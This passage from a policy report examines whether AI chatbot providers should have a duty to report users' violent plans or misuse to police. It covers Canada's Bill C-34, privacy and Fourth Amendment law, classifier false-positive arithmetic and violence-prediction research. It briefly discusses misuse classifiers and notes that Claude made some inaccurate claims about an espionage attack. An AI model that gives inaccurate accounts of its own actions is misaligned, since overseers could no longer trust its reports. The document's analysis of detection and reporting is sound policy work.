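Section 52 might allow a stronger duty. It obliges operators to take any measures that the Commission sets by regulation for situations in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and calling the police could arguably be such a measure. But the rest of the bill suggests that its drafters did not intend this. The bill requires consultation with the Privacy Commissioner on the police guidelines but not on regulations under section 52, which would be a strange omission if those regulations could make operators send private conversations to the police. Section 128 also requires a later review of the Act to recommend whether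 to impose an obligation to notify law enforcement, so the drafters evidently thought they had left that question open.

#### What operators would have to disclose

Chatbot operators would have to file a digital safety plan with the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police. It must also state how many notifications the operator made, which agencies received them and in what circumstances. The public version must leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation. DLA Piper reads these provisions as requiring operators to be transparent about their policies rather than to act on an incident.

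Publication would still improve on current practice. Outsiders could compare companies, and an operator with millions of users and no referrals would face pressure to explain why. But unless the Commission used its power to require further information, the plans would not show how many cases an operator had reviewed and decided not to report, as OpenAI did with one case in June 2025.

When a social media company takes down content that incites violence, it must preserve the content and related data for a year. It also must not tell users that it has reported their content to the police. A chatbot operator would have neither obligation under this bill, although lost chat records or a tipped-off user could hamper an investigation just as badly.

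The bill also places its duties on the company that operates the chatbot. If the person in case D writes in a deployer's app, the deployer would probably count as the operator, but only if its app is large enough or the government has designated it. The company running the underlying model could see the same words, and not even the guidelines would apply to it.

#### Progress through Parliament

Members of Parliament debated the bill in October and sent it to the House of Commons heritage committee. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) wrote that the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. Geist criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations.

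MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so its minister, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments succeed. Miller told the committee that he was open to changes. *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (Collins, 2026) reports one that would extend the bill to gaming. According to MediaPolicy.ca, the main disputes are over a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hateful content.

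The committee could still add a duty to report. If it doesn't, the question goes to the section 128 review, which must begin within three years of that section coming into force. The minister has up to a year after the review ends to present its report to Parliament. DLA Piper expects the law to take years to come fully into force. On that schedule, Parliament might not receive a recommendation on whether to add the duty until 2030 or later.

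## The case against a duty: privacy and free expression

Opponents of a duty to report think that redrafting it would not fix its main problem. A company has to examine what everyone writes to find the few people who are planning violence, and a duty would send some of the other people's words to the police. This objection is strongest in case D, the planned shooting. It is much weaker in case B, because a provider can warn a deployer about a stolen key without revealing anyone's conversation.

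### What people tell chatbots

Christakis (2026) writes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that hundreds of millions of people confide in chatbots every day about their symptoms, money worries, legal strategies and emotional crises, although nothing like professional secrecy covers what they write. Jim Richberg, a security executive, told a conference that more than one in seven North American teenagers takes mental health advice from a chatbot every week (Global News, *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

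The police can already get users' conversations with AI, but usually only through a legal process. OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it gives US authorities the user data they ask for, except in an emergency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, thinks a warrant should always be required. Under a duty to report, the company would read the conversation first, and the police would receive it without showing a court any grounds for suspicion.

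Canadian law professor Michael Geist doubts that such a duty would stop at chatbots. Almost everything people write now passes through a technology company, including texts, emails and stored documents. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) writes that a low reporting standard would presumably come to cover all of it. He told BetaKit, in *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*, that few people would want Google to monitor emails and report on them, and that a chatbot is not significantly different.

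A chatbot answers its users, so its provider, unlike an email company, has a reason to check whether the product is helping someone plan a killing. But that is mainly a reason to control the answers, and doesn't by itself justify telling the police what the user wrote.

Much of what a provider might report is also lawful. A person who tells a chatbot about a violent wish has usually not threatened anyone, since the supposed victim never hears it. The same words could come from a novelist or from someone trying to get rid of the thought.

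### How penalties could lead to over-reporting

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI then disclosed that its staff reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and that it might refer some of them to the police. Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that the disclosure angered many people.

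Techdirt, a US technology policy blog, blamed the public demand for liability, which it said always produces "more surveillance, more snitching, and less privacy for everyone". It argued that a company that fears lawsuits finds ways to shift the risk, such as calling the police, rather than acquiring better judgment. Techdirt added that a police visit can be deadly for a suicidal person, because some people provoke officers into shooting them. OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases avoided that danger, but a broad duty might not.

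The Raine case supports this theory less than it appears to, because OpenAI's staff were already reviewing flagged conversations in June 2025, when they debated whether to call the police about the future Tumbler Ridge shooter. The lawsuit may have prompted OpenAI to describe the practice, but the practice already existed. One reader also replied to Techdirt that more privacy means fewer interventions, some of which might save lives, and that opponents should admit this.

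Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF), a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes a similar prediction about Bill C-34. In his Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that vague obligations and penalties of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue will lead companies to send "false positives" to the police to be safe. He expects users to learn to avoid subjects that are lawful to discuss, such as terrorism, extremist ideas, crime and mental illness.

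Neilson's argument applies better to a duty to report than to this bill. The bill would refer users to a crisis service without sending the service their conversations, and its guidelines on calling the police are only advisory. Still, a cautious legal department might treat its regulator's guidelines as compulsory.

US companies could face the same uncertainty without any new statute. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union expects more lawsuits to settle what responsibility companies have to report, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026). Until then, a company that wants to avoid being sued over a death has a reason to report more than courts would eventually require.

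### The comparison with therapists and lawyers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that conversations with an AI should have legal protection similar to that for conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, relays a version of this argument based on the confidentiality of therapy. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the lab, replied that therapists who know someone will get hurt "have an obligation to warn them", and wondered whether the same should apply when a person uses a chatbot in place of a therapist.

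Calo's reply is good because every profession Altman mentions has an exception for danger. Most US states recognise some version of the *Tarasoff* duty for therapists. Professional rules in most states permit lawyers to reveal a client's secret to prevent a death, but do not require it. Altman's comparison therefore supports confidentiality with an exception for threats to life, but does not settle whether disclosure in those cases should be required or only permitted.

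The comparison with therapists does help opponents of a duty in another way. A therapist hears a threat because a patient chose to make it to someone they know, and no software monitors every therapy session in the country and sends the worrying ones to a stranger. A law could copy the whole arrangement by making conversations with AI confidential by default, even in lawsuits and ordinary police inquiries, and letting the provider break that confidence only in a narrow class of emergencies. This would also benefit OpenAI, which was resisting a demand for users' conversations in a copyright case when Altman first raised the idea.

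### What privacy law allows

#### The United States

The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers of communication and remote computing services from disclosing what their users write, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains. Congress passed the Act in 1986, so it isn't clear whether it covers chatbots. Lawyers on a conference panel, summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, thought it probably covers many of them, but that a court could decide otherwise because its definitions are outdated. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, US providers are freer to disclose conversations than most people in this debate assume.

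If it does, a provider needs one of the exceptions in *Section 2702*. One lets it give messages that appear to concern a crime to the police, but only if it obtained them "inadvertently". A company whose classifiers search for crime would have trouble claiming it found them inadvertently, so Case D depends on the emergency exception.

That exception does not cover warnings to the intended victim, and the Act defines the contents of a message to include its substance and meaning, so even a paraphrase counts. A provider that told a woman "one of our users says he will kill you" might break federal law unless the user had consented, perhaps through the terms of service. A state can't require a warning that federal law forbids, so Congress would have to add an exception for victims before state courts could extend *Tarasoff* to AI companies.

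Technical records are easier to share than message contents. The Act lets a provider give non-content information, such as network addresses and times, to anyone except a government. The provider could therefore send an attacked hospital most of what the hospital needs to search its logs.

#### Europe

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for giving personal data to the police. Three of the bases in Article 6 could apply: a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, and the provider's own legitimate interests. The preamble says that reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case counts as a legitimate interest, unless the provider has a binding duty of secrecy.

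Conversations about violence often mention mental illness, and Article 9 of the GDPR protects health data more strictly than ordinary personal data. A provider can rely on vital interests to disclose health data only if the person it describes is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and someone planning a shooting is usually capable. A statute could provide another legal basis if it was proportionate and protected the person's rights. A European provider would therefore be on firmer legal ground disclosing a conversation under a clear duty than disclosing it voluntarily.

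A provider that acts as a deployer's processor may use personal data only on the deployer's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If it decides on its own to send an end user's messages to the police, it risks taking on a controller's legal responsibility for that decision.

#### Canada

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must tell them about the disclosure in writing without delay.

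Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. According to the justice minister's statement on Bill C-34, tabled in the House of Commons in October, a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. JCCF (2026) warned in May that some proposed responses to Tumbler Ridge might fail this test.

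Canadian courts are also less willing than American ones to let a company waive its users' privacy. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police needed legal authority to get an internet subscriber's identity, even though the provider had handed it over on request. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, and CCLA, a civil liberties association, (2026) argue that police cannot rely on a third party's consent at all. They were objecting to the "voluntary" disclosure provisions of Bill C-22, a separate bill on police access to data. *Spencer* concerned a police request, so it does not settle whether police may read a report that a company sends unprompted.

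Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has not opposed reporting outright. In March, Global News quoted him saying that Canada could protect people from imminent harm in a way that respects privacy and includes "appropriate thresholds".

#### Contracts with deployers

A bank that builds a chatbot will normally want its contract with the AI provider to keep prompts confidential, partly because it has promised its own customers confidentiality. Such contracts commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. In case A, the provider could therefore breach the contract by choosing to send the police a bank customer's request for malware, but not if the law required it to. Immunity for voluntary reports would protect the provider, but it would leave the bank's customers with less protection than the contract seemed to give them.

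### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution normally requires police to get a warrant before searching something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. For decades, courts held that people lose that expectation in information they hand to a company. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court refused to protect a customer's bank records. The Court has since narrowed the rule. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it held that police carried out a search when they obtained a man's phone location history from Google, and it compared that history with emails and documents that people store on a company's servers but still regard as their own.

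A saved conversation with a chatbot looks much like those documents. As of May, federal courts did not appear to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects such conversations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). *Chatrie*, decided in June, makes protection more likely.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If a company searches its users' files for its own reasons and reports what it finds, the police may look at the same material without a warrant. This private-search doctrine does not apply when the company was acting for the government or when officials look at more than the company did.

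#### Acting for the government

A law can turn a private search into a government search even if it doesn't require the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered rules that allowed railways to test their workers for drugs and alcohol. Railways could choose whether to conduct some of the tests, but the government had removed legal barriers to them and made plain that it wanted both the tests and their results. The court held that this was enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply.

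The federal duty to report child sexual abuse material has survived the claim that it makes providers agents of the government. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), for instance, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, because the statute required Google to report what it found but not to search for it.

#### Looking further than the company did

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had identified one image attached to an email as known child abuse material by comparing hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. AOL sent the email and its four attachments to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened them all. The appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that the center was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent, and that it had gone beyond AOL's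 search by opening the email and the three images the software had not matched.

Later courts have disagreed about files that software has matched but no employee has viewed. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and in *Miller*, appeals courts allowed police to open such files without a warrant, since a hash match makes the file's contents almost certain. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court required a warrant, because an officer who looks at an image learns more than the company knew. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the court also rejected the government's reliance on the private search but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The courts eventually upheld the use of the evidence against Ackerman for the same reason.

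This doctrine is harder to apply to threats than to images. There is no library of known threats to match a message against, and a classifier can give only a probability that a message is a threat. If nobody at the company has read the conversation, an officer who reads it will almost certainly learn something new, so even the reasoning in *Miller* might not excuse the lack of a warrant.

#### What a statute would have to avoid

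A US law on reporting threats should not order providers to scan conversations. Offering immunity only to providers that scan, or letting the police choose what the classifiers look for, would also be risky after *Skinner*. An employee should read whatever the provider sends to officials, and officials should get a warrant before reading more. If a statute created Van Dort's tipline and gave it special powers, a court might well treat it as a government body, like the center in *Ackerman*, and its experts could not then freely read the rest of a user's conversations either.

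The hardest question is whether the law may compel a provider to hand over the conversation. The child abuse statute leaves that choice to the provider. Threat assessors would probably need the text, but a law that required providers to disclose it would look more like a demand for private papers without a warrant. A safer law would require the provider to report the basic facts and preserve the conversation, and the police would then apply for a warrant. If there were no time for that, they could rely on the Fourth Amendment's emergency exception.

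Courts can issue such warrants for chatbot records. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2025 case in which federal investigators knew a child exploitation suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and the investigators got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had asked it. But those investigators already knew about the crime, while in case D the police may not know there is anyone to investigate.

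A constitutional defect in a reporting duty would harm prosecution more than prevention. An unlawful report could still lead police to stop a shooting, but a court might then exclude the reported messages from the trial, along with evidence that the police found through them.

### Evidence of silence and of mistaken reports

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, believes people tell chatbots about their distress because the conversation feels private and free of judgment. If worrying remarks were reported to the police, "the most vulnerable users may stop disclosing". But Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety pledges after Tumbler Ridge aren’t AI regulation*, acknowledges that nobody has studied this effect. People reacted angrily to OpenAI's 2025 disclosure of its policy, but that doesn't show they changed what they typed. OpenAI could find out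 by comparing how often users raised sensitive subjects before and after the disclosure.

Research on other kinds of surveillance gives indirect support. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the June 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US government. Those readers had little reason to think that anyone would report them, so a chatbot whose provider is known to report users to the police might have a larger effect. On the other hand, the effect might be smaller for lonely people whose only confidant is the chatbot, because giving it up is harder than skipping an encyclopedia article.

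A study of therapists' duties is more relevant. Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared US states that adopted *Tarasoff*-style laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. This may be because patients avoided treatment or hid their violent thoughts, or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. Edwards measured homicides, not what happened in therapy, so he couldn't determine which of these occurred. States that adopted the duty may also have differed in other ways. One such estimate shouldn't settle the question, but it does mean that supporters can't simply assume a duty to warn saves lives.

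Most of the evidence on mistaken referrals comes from individual cases. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures as child abuse and closed his account, so he lost his email, phone number and family photographs. The police obtained his searches, location history and messages, and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, and he had no effective way to make it reverse the decision.

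A mistaken report about a planned shooting could do more harm, because armed officers might go to the person's home. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, killed an unarmed man after a hoax caller reported a shooting and hostages at his address. An honest report from a provider would usually be more accurate and less alarming than a hoax. No one seems to have published a count of mistaken referrals by chatbot companies or of the police visits that followed them. OpenAI told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families, which is plausible, but the company was also defending its decision not to call the police.

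### Safeguards that supporters offer

Supporters of a duty accept many of these risks and try to reduce them. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, would apply the duty only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case, starting with the most serious and credible threats. This would keep most jokes and novels away from the police, and review by an employee would make a report easier to use in court. But it would not reduce the scanning, and strangers would read more private conversations.

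Despite the warning about vulnerable users, Bélisle-Pipon wants Parliament to set binding thresholds for referral and create an independent body that can tell violent thoughts from real intentions. Bélisle-Pipon thinks a law that the public can read and challenge would be better for privacy than the present arrangement, in which OpenAI applies rules it wrote itself. This is a serious answer to Techdirt and JCCF, because without a duty OpenAI could still read flagged conversations and call the police.

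Telling users after a company has reported them to the police would help to correct mistakes. PIPEDA's rule on emergencies is a useful model, although the police would sometimes need to delay the notice to protect an investigation. Users should be able to see what the company sent, add an explanation, and ask the company and the police to delete the report if they found no danger. Without notice, an innocent user might never know why the police had their name on file.

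OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, asked Parliament in November to make companies assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression. It also wants the new regulator to address those effects in written reasons when it reviews safety plans or issues orders and guidance, according to Schuler in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. That might restrain a regulator that would otherwise hear mainly about threats companies had missed.

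Geist would leave the reporting standard alone at first and require companies to publish their criteria for calling the police and the total number of disclosures they make each year. If the criteria proved too strict, the government could develop a uniform standard. Annual totals would show a sudden rise in reports but not how many were mistaken. Counting the mistaken reports would require the police to tell the company or a regulator how often they investigated and found no danger.

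## How reliably providers can recognise misuse

Supporters and opponents of a duty to notify disagree first about how many of the people who seem dangerous to providers really are. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but it hasn't said which figures the report will include. For now, anyone who wants an answer has to estimate it from how rare real plans to do harm are and how often detectors make mistakes.

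### Why rare events produce false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real cases of misuse that a detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it matters most to a police officer deciding what to do with a report. Precision depends on how common real cases are as well as on how good the detector is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has a billion users and that 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else. Even this low error rate produces about 100,000 false flags alongside the 90 correct ones. Employees then read the flagged conversations and report 90 per cent of the real cases and 1 per cent of the false ones to the police. The police receive 81 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so about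 7.5 per cent of the reports are correct, and 19 of the planners go unreported.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Real reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 users are planning attacks | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 10 users are planning attacks | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.001% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
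| Classifier wrongly flags 0.1% | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Reviewers pass on 0.1% of false flags | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Reviewers pass on 10% of false flags | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Classifier catches 99% of planners | 89 | 1,000 | 8.2% |
| Classifier catches 50% of planners | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |

Reducing false flags at either stage improves precision, the share of flags that are correct. Catching more of the planners hardly improves it. Precision would also rise if there were more planners, but no provider controls that number.

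The example probably overstates how well providers can recognise misuse, for two reasons. The innocent conversations that the classifier wrongly flags are the ones that look most like real plans, so reviewers may well struggle with them too. The example also counts users, whereas software often scores single messages or exchanges. If each user sent 100 messages a month and the software wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of messages at random, about ten million people would get at least one false flag. The real number would be lower, because false flags cluster on the same people, such as crime writers.

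Reviewing 100,000 flags at ten minutes each would take about ten reviewers a year, and reviewing ten million in the same time would take about a thousand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing material in ChatGPT messages.

A provider that acts only when its classifier is very confident will raise fewer false flags but miss more real cases. According to the Raine family's complaint against OpenAI, the company's software flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. Raine later killed himself. A 90 per cent threshold would have discarded 94 per cent of the flags, though the remaining 23 should have been enough for someone to look at his messages. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised Canada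 that it would periodically reassess its thresholds for detecting violence, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database.

### What tests of classifiers have found

The most detailed recent test covers mental health crises, including threats to other people. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) evaluated a filter made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them worked. They used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of which expressed a crisis, and two clinicians labelled each one. The filter caught 99 per cent of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the other messages. On 794 messages from another company's dataset, it caught 98 per cent of the crises but wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the other messages.

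Nelson and colleagues also projected how the filter would perform if 2 per cent of messages expressed a crisis. At the lower error rate, 72 per cent of its flags would be right, but the same calculation gives about 12 per cent at the higher rate. OpenAI's moderation tool raised almost no false alarms on the first dataset, but it missed 58 per cent of the crises, partly because its categories don't cover all the same kinds of crisis. The researchers concluded that even the best filters would produce many false alarms when crises are rare, and that people should check the alerts.

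Even these results may be optimistic. In the main dataset, 91 per cent of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and only 100 messages were specifically about violence towards others. The harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance and diet. A filter that can tell those from a death threat may still mistake a line in a thriller for a real threat.

Anthropic's figures from real traffic are much lower, but they cover a different kind of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for its predecessor. The false-positive rate cannot be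 much above 0.05 per cent, and is lower if some flags were correct. It could still be five times the rate in the example.

Weapons instructions are also easier to recognise than threats. A recipe for nerve gas is dangerous whoever asks for it, so the classifier can identify it from the text alone. But "I'm going to kill him" may be a plan, a joke or dialogue, depending on what the writer meant.

Better models should help with some of this. Mariaccia (2025), in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, found that capable general-purpose models recognised misuse better than systems built for supervision. But someone still has to decide what counts as misuse. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment, written for a language model to apply, that runs to more than 300 lines because each rule settles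 a borderline case. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes that people often disagree about what violent content is, and warns against relying on language models to interpret what is happening offline. A statute that said only "serious threat" would leave each provider to write its own detailed definition.

### How well people predict violence

Most of the accuracy in the example comes from human reviewers, who discard 99 per cent of the false flags. Research on trained clinicians gives little reason to expect reviewers to be that accurate. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. In that time, 53 per cent of the patients whom clinicians had expected to be violent were violent, compared with 36 per cent of a matched group who had caused no such concern.

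Structured assessments do somewhat better. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of nearly 25,000 people. About 41 per cent of those rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit violence, compared with 9 per cent of those rated as low risk. The tools were better at identifying people who would not commit violence than people who would. Their precision would be much lower among ordinary chatbot users, because violence was common in the groups studied.

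A provider's reviewers have an easier job than the clinicians in one respect. Many false flags will be obvious jokes or homework that anyone can dismiss, whereas the clinicians were choosing among patients who were all in some difficulty. After dismissing the obvious cases, however, reviewers are left with the hard ones, which clinicians judge badly.

Threat-assessment teams try to overcome this problem by investigating the user. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, says that judging a threat involves finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem able to carry it out, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*. It is hard to measure how often such teams are right, because if they step in and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or the person may have been harmless.

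Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. The police can check more, but they would still see only the conversations selected by employees or software.

### What a conversation adds

Marple thinks a chatbot conversation is in some ways easier to judge than a search query, because it contains much more than a cryptic search for "how to bomb". The case of Matthew Livelsberger supports this. Five days before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, he asked ChatGPT about an explosive, how much he could legally buy, where to get supplies along his route, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. Any one of these questions could be innocent, but together they look like a plan. However, OpenAI's investigator found them only after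 the police had named him, when hindsight made the plan much easier to see.

Some warning signs are spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety information from one chat to another. In the company's own tests, safe responses in cases of possible harm to others improved by 52 per cent. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and the tests measured how well ChatGPT answered, so they don't show how reliably it identifies dangerous people. The notes are also not always accurate, scoring 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so a report to the police should rely on the user's messages rather than the notes.

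A longer conversation can also contain more false statements. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns, according to 박's Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026). OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and it was right to be alarmed even if the guns did not exist. An officer who read two months of his messages saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today. The man pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

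Police may not get the context that the provider has. The Florida officer saw the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. In Brazil, a farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed on information about conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his son. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complained that investigators received only his client's queries. Without the replies, police cannot tell whether a user introduced a violent scene or was answering a suggestion from the chatbot.

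Marple names fiction, fantasy and research as sources of false positives, including researchers who write convincing threats to see how a chatbot responds. A reviewer can look for signs of fiction, such as chapters, characters and revisions, but can't dismiss a conversation just because the user calls it a story or a test. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, said they were testing defences. For security work, a provider can establish some of the facts in advance, as OpenAI now does by reviewing and approving certain users under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but few people would want novelists to have to register in the same way.

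### What appeals reveal about mistakes

The closest published figure to an error rate is the share of appeals against bans that succeed. Anthropic granted about 3 per cent of appeals in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and a similar share in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). Both the number of bans and the share of successful appeals rose sharply in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

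| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or it may have become more willing to admit them. Either way, bans and appeals don't show the error rate for misuse, because some bans are for other reasons, many innocent people never appeal, and some guilty people do.

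Online platforms reverse a far higher share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed through their internal systems under the Digital Services Act. Anthropic's lower figure could reflect better decisions or a less generous appeals process. Users also cannot appeal police reports they never hear about, so appeals data would not include mistakes in those reports.

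### Misuse that leaves technical traces

A stolen key is easier to recognise than a violent intention, partly because it is more common. Suppose thieves hold 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 customer keys. A crude detector catches 90 per cent of the stolen keys and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, producing 900 correct warnings and 990 false ones. Its false-positive rate is a hundred times the violence classifier's, but nearly half its warnings are right, even without human review.

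The owner of the key can also settle the matter by comparing the times and network addresses of the suspicious requests with its own logs. In an active intrusion, the provider may see the commands that the attacker's AI agent runs and what the target's computers send back, and the target can look for the same commands in its records. No record can confirm that someone will commit a shooting in the future. In the Florida case, the police could check the threat partly because the man had also harassed the woman directly and she had kept screenshots.

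Technical evidence also has limits. A model's account of an attack can be wrong, as some of Claude's claims in the espionage campaign were, and a hired security tester leaves much the same traces as a criminal. But the organisation under attack can usually find out with one internal inquiry whether it hired a tester.

Reports of child sexual abuse show the same contrast. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 84 per cent came from matching files against known images. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the same six months, compared with about 200 referrals about violence in the following quarter. The large number of child-safety reports is therefore weak evidence that providers could report violent plans equally well.

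### Whether one standard can cover all four cases

Classifier designers already treat different kinds of misuse differently. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an openly available classifier, gives the example of automatically blocking a cyberattack request when confidence is high. A less certain request for regulated advice would instead go to a stronger classifier or a person. A law could likewise set the standard for notification according to how much harm a false alarm would do and how easily the recipient could check it.

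In case B, the stolen key, an automated flag should be enough for the provider to warn the deployer. A mistaken warning wastes some of the deployer's time, but waiting for a reviewer could do it far more harm. In case A, the request for malware, a person needs to read the exchange before the provider names an end user to the bank, because the bank may close an innocent customer's account. The reviewer doesn't have to be sure, since the bank can check further.

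The provider can hardly be more certain in case C, the pasted customer records, because only the employer has the relevant facts. A law that required the provider to establish those facts before sending a notice would produce almost no notices, while one that required a notice for every match would overwhelm employers with them.

For Case D, the planned shooting, actual knowledge is too strict a standard because the crime has not happened, while reporting every automated flag would send the police 100,000 names in the example. A trained reviewer's reasonable suspicion would be a better trigger, but it would still produce about twelve false reports for each real one. That error rate might be acceptable if specialists screened the reports first, but it would be much harder to defend if every report sent armed officers to someone's door.

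## What mandatory reporting by banks and online platforms has produced

Since 1996, US banks have had to report customers on suspicion alone, a standard close to the one suggested above for case D, the planned shooting. These suspicious activity reports (SARs) go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million of them in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Online platforms filed 21 million reports in 2025 under the separate duty to report child sexual exploitation.

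### How a bank reports a suspicion

The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, sets out the rule in *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must report a completed or attempted transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide that it does
- the customer is trying to evade the bank reporting rules
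- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank has looked for a reasonable explanation without finding one.

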